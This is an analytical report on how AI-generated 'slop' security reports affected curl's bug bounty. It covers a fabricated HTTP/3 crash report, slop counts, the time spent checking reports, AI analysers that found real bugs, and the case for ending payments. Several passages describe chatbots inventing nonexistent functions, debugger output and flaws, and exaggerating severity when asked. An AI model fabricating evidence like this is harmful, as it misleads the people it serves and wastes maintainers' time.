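- long dashes, emoji and a great many bullet points
- far too much text.

Signs of AI use in answers to follow-up questions included frequent apologies, excessive length and a tendency to go off topic. Stenberg concluded that the reporter was often only pasting messages to and from a chatbot.

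An honest researcher who used AI for translation could submit a report with several of these signs of AI writing, so they identify slop only when the report also makes a false claim. They are also missing from reports whose senders rewrote the chatbot's answer, so the label probably leaves out more slop than it wrongly includes. In the same May announcement, the team promised to instantly ban anyone whose report it judged to be slop. That gave the team a reason for caution, because a mistaken label could shut out someone who might later find a real flaw.

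### An invented crash

On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user called evilginx sent curl a report about HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. HTTP/3 can carry several streams of data over one connection. As evilginx (2025), in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, described it, the attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sets up a web server using aioquic, an existing HTTP/3 library, and changes the library with a patch included in the report.
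2. When curl connects, the server opens many streams and fills them with the letter A.
3. The server then tells curl that stream 3 depends on stream 7 and that stream 7 depends on stream 3.
4. curl gets caught in this circle, overwrites its own memory and crashes. An attacker might even be able to run code on the victim's machine.

The report included a seemingly convincing session from GDB, a debugger that lets programmers inspect a program when it crashes. The session appeared to show curl 8.13.0 crashing in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, with the value `4141414141414141` in one of the processor's registers (its small internal memory slots). The hexadecimal code for the letter A is 41, so the attacker's data had apparently ended up in a register it should never reach.

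The function did not exist, so curl could not have crashed there. Stenberg's slides say that the crash does not occur and that the debugger session and register contents were also made up. The team closed the report as not applicable.

Harry Sintonen, who had earned more from curl's bounty than anyone else, said the report also supplied patches for code that did not exist, which made the attack impossible to reproduce. If someone pointed out that a function was missing, he said, the sender referred to an older or newer version and gave a made-up identifier for it.

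Some of the carelessness is visible without any knowledge of HTTP/3. The patch's header lists nine additional lines, but only five follow. A comment in the attack program gives the number of streams as 100, but the code below it opens 50. Honest reports also contain small slips like these, so they would not have settled the matter. Someone had to know curl's HTTP/3 code well enough to confirm that the function did not exist under another name or in another version.

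The oldest entry on Stenberg's public list of slop dates from October 2023, the day before curl announced the serious flaw CVE-2023-38545. The reporter claimed that the secret fix had already leaked online, and mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard's answer had mixed up details of older flaws that curl had deliberately published.

### The counts

| Period | Reports | Labelled AI slop | Share |
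|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | 6 | 7% |
| 1 January to 9 May 2025 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| 10 May to 28 November 2025 | 108 | 22 | 20% |
| 1 January to 28 November 2025 | 140 | 28 | 20% |

The figures for 2024 and for the whole period to 28 November come from Stenberg's weekly email of that date. The figures to 9 May come from Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, and the third row is the difference. The total of 32 is hard to reconcile with the running totals, which suggest only about 19 reports by 23 April. Either about 13 reports arrived in just over two weeks or the two totals cover slightly different sets of reports. If the total were smaller, the share for early 2025 would be higher.

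A much lower figure comes from April 2025, when bagder counted 11 reports marked as AI slop among the 520 received since the programme began, or 2%. Most of those six years predate the problem, so the 2% is a poor guide to the share of slop the team was receiving by then.

Outsiders can check the numbers against a public list, bagder's *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which had 36 entries on 23 November 2025. Subtracting two from 2023 and six for 2024 leaves 28, the number Stenberg gave for 2025 five days later. The slop count therefore seems to be a count of this list, and anyone can read the reports on it.

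The same page says that several other reports were highly suspicious but were not included. Stenberg also wrote in the November email that he was counting slop "rather conservatively", so the 20% is best read as a minimum.

Stenberg gave a total of 181 reports for the full year but does not seem to have stated in words how many were slop. The best substitute is 35, which a reader took from his graph in December. That is 19% of 181, and the true share could be higher but not lower, because more slop may have arrived before the year ended. Even if half of the 41 reports received after 28 November had been slop, the share for the year would be 27%.

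The share of reports labelled AI slop held steady during 2025. It was around a fifth in May, when curl had received 32 reports, and still a fifth in November, after another 108.

In his February slides, Stenberg informally estimated AI slop at "30-70% of submissions", adding that the exact rate is hard to assess. For 2025, that would mean 54 to 127 reports. This wide range reflects an impression rather than a measurement, but even its lower end is well above the labelled share.

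### The confirmed rate without slop

If AI slop had caused the fall in the confirmed rate, removing it from both years should bring the rates close together.

| Period | Confirmed rate, all reports | Confirmed rate without labelled slop |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 of 86, or 12.8% | 11 of 80, or 13.8% |
| 2025, to 28 November | at most 8 of 140, or 5.7% | at most 8 of 112, or 7.1% |

The fall between the years is 7.1 percentage points with the reports labelled as slop and 6.6 without them, so those reports account for less than a tenth of it. The number of reports without the label also rose, from 80 in all of 2024 to 112 in the first eleven months of 2025.

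Of the 32 reports counted in the May email, two were real vulnerabilities, ten were ordinary bugs and six were AI slop. The other 14 were false or useless but not labeled as slop. Stenberg added that some of them might be slop too, since "it isn't always easy to tell".

Adding the slop to those 14 gives 20 useless reports, or 63%. In January 2024, before slop was common, the share of reports that were neither vulnerabilities nor bugs was 66%. By this measure, the reports of early 2025 were no worse than those of the previous five years, but a larger share of the useful ones were ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. However, 32 reports is a small sample, and no similar breakdown exists for the autumn, when the volume rose sharply.

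For AI slop to explain the whole fall, at least 82 of the 2025 reports, or 59%, would have to be slop, about three times the number that the team labelled. The eight confirmed flaws would then come from the other 58 reports, which matches the 2024 rate of 13.8%. A slop share of 59% is within Stenberg's range of 30% to 70%. At 30%, the rate without slop would be only about 8%, and most of the fall would need another cause. The calculation assumes that the team caught all the slop in 2024. If it missed some, even more of the 2025 reports would have to be unlabelled slop.

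### Why the other reports got worse

Stenberg's preferred explanation was hidden AI use. In November 2025 he wrote that he could not otherwise understand "why security researchers have become so stupid this year". He reached this explanation by elimination, and in December he admitted it was only a theory.

The disclosure question failed, which suggests that people were willing to conceal their use of AI. By the end of 2025, concealment was becoming rare because signs of AI use were so common. AI was "now almost always used", according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, and one report had run to 736 lines when 20 would have been enough.

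Many senders also made the same mistake. Stenberg mentioned at the start of January 2026 that a large number of recent reports concerned "CRLF injections", in which line-break characters are used to insert extra commands into a message. In the cases sent to curl, only the user running curl could insert these characters, so nobody was under attack. The team received so many of these claims that it added an explanation to its policy. The repetition could have come from chatbots giving similar answers to similar questions, or from people copying an idea from each other's published reports.

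But using AI does not in itself make a report false. By April 2026 almost every report showed signs of AI use, yet the confirmed rate had recovered to 15–16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos*. Asked what curl had done to cause the improvement, bagder (2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". If he is right, the problem in 2025 was that many people trusted tools that were not yet good enough. Hidden AI use would then explain the bad reports only if people also failed to check the results.

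Stenberg also blamed the reward money. He told his audience in February that the maximum reward of $10,000 was a "pipe dream" that led people to call every flaw critical. Joshua Rogers, a security researcher who reported many bugs to curl in 2025, said in Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties* (2026) that the price of a lunch in Sweden can be a great deal of money elsewhere. Sintonen concluded from evilginx's public record on HackerOne that some other projects seemed to have rewarded fake reports, perhaps because paying was cheaper than hiring an expert to analyse them.

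The reward alone cannot explain the timing, because curl's payments for Medium and High flaws had not changed since September 2023. However, AI had reduced the effort needed to make a claim to almost nothing, and a small chance of a few hundred dollars is more attractive if trying takes five minutes instead of a week. The reward and AI together therefore explain the timing better than either does alone. Still, some people needed no reward. After Stenberg's talk, an audience member said that their project had never offered a bounty and had seen such reports increase by 600%. Stenberg thought that many senders sincerely believed they were helping.

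When he closed the programme, Stenberg (2026) also suggested that researchers might have already found the easy flaws in the first five years. This could help explain the drop in real finds in 2024. It explains much less of the fall in the rate in 2025, which came mostly from additional bad reports. A shortage of easy flaws does not produce those. The remaining flaws may also have been hard to find only with the methods people were using, since new AI tools began to find many in the second half of 2025.

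### AI tools that found real bugs

In May 2025 Stenberg said curl had still not received a single valid security report made with AI help. The first one he knew of arrived on 11 August, from the team behind Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding unknown vulnerabilities. curl published the flaw as CVE-2025-9086. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) adds that he did not know how much of the work people had done, and that the exchange had felt "very human".

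In mid-September Rogers reported a mistake in krb5-ftp, a little-used feature for secure file transfers. It would have received a CVE number, but another bug stopped the code from working, so nobody could reach the flaw. The team removed the feature. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of them found with the ZeroPath analyser, and later sent lists of 47 and 158. Stanislav Fort of Aisle reported a real vulnerability on 23 September and sent about twenty other issues. By 10 October the two men had submitted over 400.

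Rogers's first list led to about 50 separate fixes, covering roughly a quarter of its entries. The rest included some false alarms, but also many points the team considered too minor to fix or did not quite agree with. Stenberg was delighted all the same, and said even the entries he dismissed often contained some insight. One difference from slop was that Rogers presented the entries as suspected defects for the maintainers to work through, while people who sent slop typically claimed to have found an emergency.

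The new AI analysers could also check code that older tools had not. A conventional analyser usually needs a finished build of the program, and curl's optional parts can be combined in far too many ways to build and test them all. The AI tools read the source code directly and compared it with its comments and with the rules of the protocols it was supposed to follow. They found that curl's code for Telnet, an old protocol for remote login, did not mark certain characters as the protocol requires. They also found a memory leak that was over a decade old.

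Stenberg's totals for these fixes vary. *A curl 2025 review* gives several hundred bugs fixed by the end of 2025, while the February slides give more than 100. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) gives two to three hundred over the previous eight to ten months, a total that also includes findings from OpenAI's Codex Security. He also counts "probably a dozen or more" published vulnerabilities. AISLE claims its system found five of curl's CVEs. Most of the findings were ordinary bugs, and curl routinely fixes several hundred of those per release.

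In the week described by Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, curl received six reports on HackerOne. Two were clearly AI slop and one was a real vulnerability, bringing the number awaiting publication in January to three. AI-powered tools had found all three. The next week, curl received twelve HackerOne reports, of which several were slop and none were confirmed, but it also received a number of good reports, some of them by email, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*.

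Rogers and Fort sent their long lists directly to the maintainers, so the HackerOne statistics don't include those either. The 20% is therefore not an error rate for AI, and nobody counted how many reports, true or false, involved AI.

Human checking seems to have mattered a great deal in 2025. Rogers reviewed the tool's analysis and added to it before sending anything. In August, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched software, including curl, for planted flaws without human help. The curl team later checked the results for genuine flaws as well, and by December it had concluded that the systems had not found any.

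## What each report cost to check

The curl team could spend hours refuting a false report that someone had written in minutes with a chatbot. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that three or four people worked on each report, often for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. The team has not published a record of its hours, so the totals below come from multiplying a reliable count of reports by his rough estimate of the time spent on each.

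### Why refuting took longer than writing

Anyone can claim that curl has a buffer overflow simply by describing one. To reject the claim, the team has to satisfy itself that the overflow can't happen, which may take several steps:

1. Check that the function named in the report exists in that version of curl.
2. Read the function and the code around it, and sometimes the rules of the protocol.
3. Build curl with the right options and run the reporter's demonstration.
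4. Ask the reporter about anything that doesn't fit, and check the answers.
5. If something does go wrong, work out whether an attacker could cause it and what harm would follow.

The team can usually reject a clumsy report at the first or second step, but it may not be sure that a plausible one is false until the fourth.

The last step can also be slow. In early August 2025 someone reported a fault that appeared reliably only when curl was running several hundred transfers at once. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2025*, describes coming home on a Sunday afternoon and spending several hours tracking it down. Discussing whether an attacker could exploit it took a few more days, and the answer was no. The time was well spent, because the report led to two bug fixes, and the case shows why the team could not reject every report it had failed to understand within an hour.

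Stenberg said in RedMonk's early 2026 interview, *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, that before AI, a report with any substance meant its sender had spent time thinking, testing and verifying. Now, he said, a person could ask a chatbot for a security problem in curl, tell it to make the problem sound horrible and fill 400 lines, and pass on the result.

Good presentation had also been a useful clue. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a research survey, well-written reports often came with careful analysis, but the hard part of triage is now testing well-structured reports rather than spotting obviously flawed ones. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, found that reports involving AI were becoming more complete and reliable over time, but that a more complete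 report was not necessarily valid.

### From minutes to hours

In October 2024, Stenberg did not think bad reports took much of the team's time. About 65% of all reports up to then had been neither vulnerabilities nor bugs, but he wrote in *curl bug-bounty stats* that the team normally dismissed these with a few minutes' work, and that worse reports were quicker to dismiss.

He did see a danger in what he called "good crap", long, good-looking reports that could take a long time to disprove. Enough of them could cause a denial of service, in which a system gets so many requests that it cannot do its normal work. He had made the same point in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, where he contrasted the quickly closed Bard report with the better-written WebSocket one.

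In a May 2025 announcement, which Willison reproduced, Stenberg wrote that the team was "effectively being DDoSed" and would charge the senders for its time if it could. Two months later, *Death by a thousand slops* estimated that each report occupied three or four people. Stenberg works full time on curl, so he could lose three hours and still have time for other things. He wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project, so a single bad report could use up all the time a colleague had for curl that week.

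The two accounts differ partly because the "few minutes" of October 2024 applied to typical rubbish, whereas the July estimate covered every report, including the good ones. Stenberg also wrote the July post during an unusually bad week, and qualified his half-hour estimate with "perhaps".

The share of useless reports was still about the same, at 67% (46 of the 69 received in 2025 up to 1 August), according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2025*. If the burden had grown by then, it was because reports were arriving faster and the false ones took longer to recognise. Stenberg wrote that recent submissions had ranged from "brainless entries to really complicated time-consuming ones".

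Inexperience may explain some of the lost time. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg told an audience in February 2026 that he had wasted "far too much time" on evilginx's invented HTTP/3 crash because he was still a little inexperienced with such reports.

### The cost of one real flaw

A report takes 1.5 person-hours to check if three people spend half an hour each on it, and 12 if four people spend three hours each. The total time needed to find one real flaw also depends on how many reports the team has to check first.

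| Assumption | Reports per real flaw | Person-hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 15% confirmed, every report at the July 2025 estimate | about 7 | 10 to 80 |
| 5% confirmed, every report at the July 2025 estimate | 20 | 30 to 240 |
| Reports up to October 2024, useless ones at five minutes each | about 6.5 | 4 to 27 |

The first row probably overstates how much checking time each confirmed flaw used to take, because it applies the 2025 estimate to an earlier period, when most bad reports took minutes. The third row corrects for that. By October 2024, curl had received about 4.3 useless reports and 1.3 ordinary bugs for every confirmed flaw. If one person dismissed each useless report in five minutes, nearly all the checking time went to the flaw and the bugs.

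The checking time per real flaw therefore tripled if only the share of reports confirmed changed, and rose about eightfold if every false report also took hours to check instead of minutes. The actual increase was probably in between, since some reports in 2025 were still easy to dismiss.

These figures cover only the work of deciding whether a flaw is real. They exclude fixing the flaw and deciding how severe it is, which Stenberg considered at least as difficult as confirming it.

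The figures also attribute all the checking time to vulnerabilities, although some of it led to bug fixes. For open-source projects, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends counting accepted fixes per maintainer-hour instead. Nobody has the data to do that exactly for curl, but 23 of the 69 reports up to August 2025 identified either a vulnerability or a bug. Using the July estimate, the curl team spent between 4.5 and 36 person-hours checking reports for each useful one it received.

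### A year of checking

At the same range per report, the 181 reports of 2025 would have taken about 270 to 2,170 person-hours in total. The upper figure is very unlikely because it assumes that four people spent three hours each on every report, and Stenberg gave three hours as the extreme. Some reports, such as a July complaint about `file://` addresses, needed almost no thought.

The assumption that every report costs the same to check is weak in any case. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which models the economics of such programs, makes the same assumption and lists it as a limitation, because dismissing an obviously worthless report takes less work than verifying a real finding.

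The team also lacked the time. If Stenberg was one of the four people on every report, his six colleagues would have had to work about 1,630 of the 2,170 hours. That averages more than five hours a week each over the year, when they might have had three hours a week for all their work on curl.

A total of a few hundred hours is more believable. Stenberg told RedMonk that each AI slop report meant "a couple of hours of work". At two hours each, 181 reports would take about 360 hours.

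Even 270 hours is a lot for a project with one full-time employee. Stenberg says he typically works 50 hours a week, so that is more than five weeks of his time. Rewards averaged about $15,000 a year, so if the team's time was worth more than about $55 an hour, checking reports cost more than the rewards did. Sponsors covered the rewards, but nobody paid his colleagues for the spare time they gave up.

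### The load week by week

curl received about two reports a week up to 1 August 2025 and about five a week for the rest of the year. Stenberg's weekly emails show how uneven the flow was.

| Week ending | Reports | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2025 | 6 | All not applicable, one of them AI slop |
| 3 October 2025 | 2 | No vulnerability |
| 21 November 2025 | 7 | No vulnerability confirmed, two reports still open |
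| 5 December 2025 | 4 | Not even a bug |
| 12 December 2025 | 6 | One vulnerability, two AI slop |
| 20 December 2025 | 12 | No vulnerability, several AI slop |
| 27 December 2025 | 9 | One vulnerability |

*Death by a thousand slops*, published on 14 July, counts eight reports in the previous week. That week overlaps with the one in Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] July 11, 2025*, which counts six, so both counts include some of the same reports.

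The autumn rise was uneven. The week described by Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 3, 2025*, was as quiet as early 2025. The four reports that Stenberg (2025) mentions for the first week of December were slightly below the average for those early months. Six reports arrived the next week and twelve the week after.

The busiest days probably came at the turn of the year. The four December emails account for 31 of the 41 reports that arrived between 28 November and 31 December, which leaves ten for the last four days of December. Another four arrived on the first two days of January, making 14 in six days. Stenberg wrote on 2 January that Christmas had brought no slowdown and that this was "possibly the most intense period of the year".

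Ten days later, at the start of the week, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, and the total for 2026 had reached twenty by that Friday, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. At January's average pace, curl would have received fewer than one in that time. Dealing with the seven reports "took a good while", though none identified a vulnerability.

When security reports arrived close together, the team couldn't put some off for later in the week, because it aimed to answer each one within 24 hours. As of October 2024, it had never missed that target. A monthly average of two or three hours a day would hide the days when reports took up all the available time.

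The part-time members had the least time to handle such peaks. If Stenberg worked on all twelve reports in the week before Christmas, two or three colleagues would have joined him on each. At half an hour per person per report, they would have spent 12 to 18 hours in total. Six colleagues with three hours each have 18 hours, so even the lower estimate would have taken most of their time for curl that week. Some of them had more than three hours. Stefan Eissing, for example, appears in the weekly emails as the developer of several new features.

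### What the hours leave out

The only evidence of the strain on the team is testimony, nearly all of it Stenberg's. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, wrote that the slop took "a serious mental toll" and was "hampering our will to live". He also complained of people who argued at great length for their finding but would not write a fix or help improve curl. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, wrote "So. Much. Wasted. Time." to sum up his feelings after the week before New Year.

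Two of Stenberg's colleagues replied in public when he posted in December that the programme was "not working". Eissing quoted the film *WarGames*: "The only winning move is not to play." Jim Fuller expected a financial correction in the industry to make people easier to reason with, and advised staying calm. Neither described their own workload in the copy of the discussion. There is no survey or record of the team's wellbeing to compare with Stenberg's account, but he had been describing the same drain on his energy since January 2024, when far fewer reports were arriving.

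A report could still take up time after it was closed. In the same week as the batch of seven, Stenberg had a long discussion with someone whose AI-generated report he had ridiculed in public. The person accused him of having "ruined their professional life". He thought that was exaggerated because he knew them only by an alias, but he acknowledged that the sender might be a teenager who had made one mistake.

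Stenberg's claim that reports displaced other work also rests on his word, though it is likely true because security came first. Even so, the project's measurable output rose. By 21 November, curl had recorded more than 3,000 changes to its code that year, far more than in any earlier year, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2025*. In mid-October, it was already fixing more bugs for its next release than for any previous one.

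Those counts cannot show what the team would have achieved with the extra hours, and they partly reflect the new AI analysers. By 17 October the team had worked through 809 possible defects from ZeroPath and Aisle, and about 15% of them led to fixes. This also took a great deal of checking, but the team had agreed to do it, and the researchers helped sort the results.

Some of the complaints were exaggerated. After the week with twelve reports, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* wrote that he felt he had done "nothing else" but handle security reports, but the same email describes getting a new encrypted messaging feature working with its first test. A week earlier, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* reported spending "many hours" on possible security issues and a few hours making curl's cookie code more efficient.

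The most serious risk is that a tired team dismisses a real flaw as another false alarm. No figure exists for this, but a low confirmed rate makes the mistake easier to make. If real reports turn up at random, the chance that twenty in a row are all false is about 4% at a confirmed rate of 15%, and 36% at a rate of 5%. The team would have regularly gone through long runs of false reports and still had to read the next one as if it might be true. After the twelve false reports in the week before Christmas, one of the next nine was real.

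## The case for ending the payments, and its weak points

Checking false reports cost the curl team hours, while sending one cost almost nothing, and in January 2026 Stenberg proposed to fix this by removing the rewards. His posts, emails and interviews add up to this argument:

1. Money draws people who submit reports without checking them.
2. Penalties do not deter those people.
3. The best finders will report flaws without payment.
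4. The other ways of reducing bad reports are worse.
5. So curl should stop paying.

There is good evidence that penalties failed. The claims about money are guesses about people's motives, and Stenberg had doubts about those claims before acting on them.

### Did money draw the careless reports?

In the document announcing the closure, quoted by TechRadar, the project blamed the bounty for tempting people to invent problems "in bad faith". Stenberg's other remarks don't fit well with the claim of bad faith. In *Death by a thousand slops* he wrote that many senders seemed to think they were helping, so removing the money might not stop the reports. In January he described such people as often ordinary people who had been misled.

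Ending the payments removes the reason to invent flaws for money, but people who believe a chatbot's false claim of a flaw may still report it. That could also explain the flood of reports at the project that had never offered a bounty.

The best evidence that money attracts bad reports comes from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects. It received reports through its own unpaid process and through huntr.com, a platform that pays finders. Most reports in its own process now involve AI in some way, but those from huntr.com seemed especially "sloppy", according to the foundation's *huntr.com discontinued*, and it stopped accepting them. The foundation gave no counts to support this impression, and huntr.com may attract different people for reasons other than money. The foundation also thought that the closure of other bounty programmes might have contributed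 to the surge in reports, which would mean that some people were moving to programmes that still paid.

However, Stenberg told RedMonk that ending the payments might not make a significant difference, because people also want credit for a curl CVE and want to put it on their CV.

### How curl compared with other paying programmes

curl's own announcement contains the most awkward evidence for the argument. With HackerOne's help, the project compared its bounty with other public open-source programmes over the previous four quarters, roughly the calendar year 2025. Stenberg reported that curl had seen more volume and more noise than the others in the group. The number of reports to curl had risen sharply. Other programmes that paid, such as those of Ruby (a programming language), Rails (a framework for building websites in Ruby) and Node.js, had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly.

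Something else must have set curl apart, because if rewards and easy access to AI were enough to cause a flood, all of these programmes should have had one. Some of the rewards even came from the same source. *Bug Bounty Programs in Open Source Projects* (codenote.pages.dev) lists both Node.js and Rails under the Internet Bug Bounty.

curl left the difference unexplained. Fame is one candidate, but Node.js and Rails are hardly obscure. Another is the programming language. curl is written in C, which allows the memory errors that chatbots often claim to have found, and 11 of the 21 titles on Stenberg's slop list in July 2025 describe one. Rails is written in Ruby, which prevents most such errors. That could explain why Rails was spared, but Node.js and the Ruby language itself contain a great deal of C or C++ code.

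Stricter entry rules don't explain it for Node.js either, because Node.js only introduced a minimum score for reporters in January 2026, after nearly all of the period HackerOne compared.

The comparison shows that money alone was not enough to cause the careless reports. But they might need both a reward and something particular to curl, such as its fame, in which case removing the reward could still stop them.

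curl may also have been early rather than unusual. Apache Log4j, which also paid for flaws, had a sudden surge in December 2025. By October 2026 Google had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme, because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

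### Why penalties failed

HackerOne penalizes bad reports mainly by lowering the sender's reputation score. A report closed as not applicable subtracts five points and a fixed flaw adds seven, so someone who sends three false reports loses 15 points and needs three real flaws to get back above the starting point. *curl bug-bounty stats* shows that only five people had earned rewards for that many curl flaws by October 2024. Opening a new account is much easier, and the old score does not carry over.

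The score can therefore influence people who want to keep a good one, but it has almost no effect on newcomers. A good score was also not a reliable sign of a good report, since the sender of the false WebSocket report in 2023 had a decent one.

Bans had the same weakness. curl had threatened since May 2025 to ban anyone who sent slop, but the problem continued, as It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026) notes. A banned person could return under a new name the next day. Stenberg also thought that if one sender went away, there were "a thousand more". If most of them sent only one or two reports, even a ban nobody could evade would have come too late to save much work.

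He hoped bans would work better on GitHub, where people tend to keep their accounts longer, but wondered if he was being too optimistic. In the RedMonk interview he suggested that projects could share information about bans, much as email providers learn from each other's spam. A project could then refuse contributions from someone ten other projects had already banned.

curl also tried embarrassment. Its notice to reporters threatened to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting the team's time. Stenberg published a list of slop reports and mocked some of them on social media. According to Brockmeier, he told his February audience that this had worked to some degree, but not well enough to end the reports.

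In his weekly email of 16 January 2026, Stenberg defended ridicule as one of the better ways to teach people never to report a flaw they don't understand and can't reproduce, but he admitted that he needed to show restraint. He knew the person who had complained about his mockery only by an alias, which suggests that the threat of exposure did not scare many people.

The Apache team that maintains Log4j has a gentler rule. According to Apache Logging Services' *Security*, the team may publish an invalid report but keeps the sender's identity secret unless the sender asks otherwise. This lets other people learn from the mistake while giving the sender less to fear.

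### Would the best finders stay?

In the same January email, Stenberg wrote that the team believed, "hope really", that people would still report real vulnerabilities without payment.

He had some support from Joshua Rogers, who had found many curl bugs with AI tools. Rogers told Elektroniktidningen that ending the bounty was a good move and that he would have done it long ago. Rogers thought the real incentive for finding a flaw in curl was fame, and that even the maximum bounty of $10,000 was not much for somebody able to find a critical one.

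Other cases also support ending the payments. A few finders had declined their rewards, and Rogers and Aisle had sent long lists of possible defects straight to the maintainers. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] August 17, 2025*, reported that curl received a valid report of a Low severity flaw in August 2025, after more than thirty false alarms in a row. The valid report came from Google's Big Sleep team, which had little need for a reward of about $500.

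But Google employees and well-known specialists are the people least likely to depend on a bounty. Rogers remarked that small rewards go further in poorer countries. That applies to careful researchers there as much as careless ones, and some of the careful ones may be unable to afford weeks of unpaid work. When asked whether ending the bounty removed an incentive to review code, Rogers agreed that it did, but said that other incentives remained.

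Losing even one or two people could matter, because five finders had received 44 of the 69 rewards by October 2024. Stenberg told RedMonk that the bounty had been particularly good at attracting professionals, the kind of people "you want on your team". In July 2025 he had accepted that some of them would lose interest without the money, and asked if that was "a hit we can/must take".

Rogers's point about fame also weakens the rest of the argument. If the fame from a curl CVE is enough to keep good researchers working for free, it is also enough to tempt people who don't check their findings. Ending the payments should therefore change both groups' behavior less the more they care about fame.

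### Charging people to report

Several people suggested charging reporters a fee or deposit, refundable if the report was sound. On the curl mailing list, Demi Marie Obenour (2025) proposed an up-front bond to reduce spam.

A deposit would discourage careless reports but have little effect on researchers who are often right. Suppose it were $50, refunded only for a confirmed vulnerability, and the average reward were $1,150, as it was over the life of curl's programme. Someone whose reports had a 1% chance of being real would lose about $38 per report on average, while a researcher who was right a quarter of the time would still gain $250.

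This works only if people judge their chances realistically. Someone convinced that a chatbot has found a critical flaw would pay the $50 and expect it back, at least the first time.

Stenberg thought a fee would probably slow people down significantly, but he gave three reasons against it in *Death by a thousand slops*. A fee seemed hostile for a project that wants to be as open as possible, neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it, and he called managing money "painful".

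Deposits could also penalize honest mistakes. Obenour had sometimes reported security issues that turned out not to be security issues, usually because of a legitimate disagreement about what counted as one. Under a strict refund rule, she would have lost her deposit. The curl team would also have had to decide whether to keep each deposit, which could have made its arguments with reporters even worse. Refunding deposits for informative reports as well would reduce both problems, but the team would still have to check each report first.

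A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested a smaller bounty, with a $10 fee per report and a $20 reward for each real flaw, and thought it might be a "cash cow". If people had sent the same 181 reports as in 2025 and about nine had been real, curl would have made roughly $1,630, or less than $5 for each of the some 360 hours spent checking them. The fee would not have paid for the team's time, so it could only have helped by deterring people from sending reports.

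In August 2025, Stenberg listed a contract or deposit as something curl could try if removing the rewards did not help enough. If curl added a deposit at that point, researchers could lose money but not earn any, so a careful researcher would have even less reason to take part than under either measure alone.

### Shutting out people with bad records

Patrick Monnerat (2025), one of the bounty's top earners, suggested that the team consider reports only from people with a positive reputation. He didn't expect this to reduce submissions much, but thought it would save the team a lot of investigation.

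Stenberg (2025) liked the idea of a minimum score for reporters. He objected to accepting a report and then immediately closing it because of the reporter's record, which he called "disrespectful even". HackerOne would have to block these reporters before they submitted anything, but he wrote that it had no such setting and did not seem very willing to help.

Yet Node.js, which used the same platform, announced a "New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports". Signal is the average number of reputation points a person has earned per report, and the minimum from January 2026 was 1.0, according to codenote.pages.dev. Someone whose past reports were all either valid or not applicable would need at least half of them to be valid. HackerOne may have added the option after August, or Stenberg may not have known about it. Either way, an alternative he had wanted to try seems to have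 been available in the month curl ended its bounty.

A minimum score removes the advantage of opening a new account only if the platform also turns away people with no record. That would exclude a first-time reporter who has found a real flaw, unless the project offers another way to report it.

Apple instead limits the number of reports per researcher. Anyone who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days or request a higher quota, according to TechSpot. A cap would not have helped curl much against many people sending one or two reports each. It can also slow productive researchers. Bynario, a seven-person team, had reported eight exploits to Apple in the previous year, and in 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks.

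Stenberg rejected filtering out AI-written reports. He told RedMonk that AI models change all the time and that he wanted to keep the good reports they helped produce. In his view, the project needed to stop abuse, whatever tool people used.

### Log4j kept its bounty

Log4j, a widely used component that records what a Java program does, faced the same choice a few weeks after curl. Its bounty on the platform YesWeHack offers €100 to €10,000 per flaw, with money from the Sovereign Tech Resilience program, according to the Apache Log4j programme page. The bounty also covers related projects such as Log4cxx and Log4net.

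The team had counted 67 submissions since July 2024, about half of them from the last two months. That fits the fuller figures in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports* (ppkarwasz, 2026), a post by Piotr Karwasz, who leads Apache's logging projects. In those figures, the 67th report arrived in January 2026.

| Period | Reports | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to November 2025 | 32 | about 2 |
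| December 2025 | 17 | 17 |
| January 2026 | 20 | 20 |
| February 2026 | 13 | 13 |

The average number of reports per month over the winter was about nine times what it had been before. The bounty had already been running for 17 months by then, so its existence does not explain why the surge came when it did. The surge also can't have started with people leaving curl, because curl was still paying in December. Karwasz thought perhaps one report in twenty described a legitimate issue, even a minor one, which was about the same proportion as at curl in 2025.

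Karwasz proposed limiting the work and keeping the bounty. The team would quickly sort reports into "serious" and "questionable", and give immediate priority only to the serious ones. The others might wait weeks or months. Each member would decide how much time to spend on reviews, and he planned to spend no more than 20% of his Log4j time on them.

Putting badly written reports in a slow queue protects the maintainers without removing anyone's reward. But a real flaw in one of those reports could sit in the queue while attackers look for it. curl would also have had to give up its 24-hour target for answering reports.

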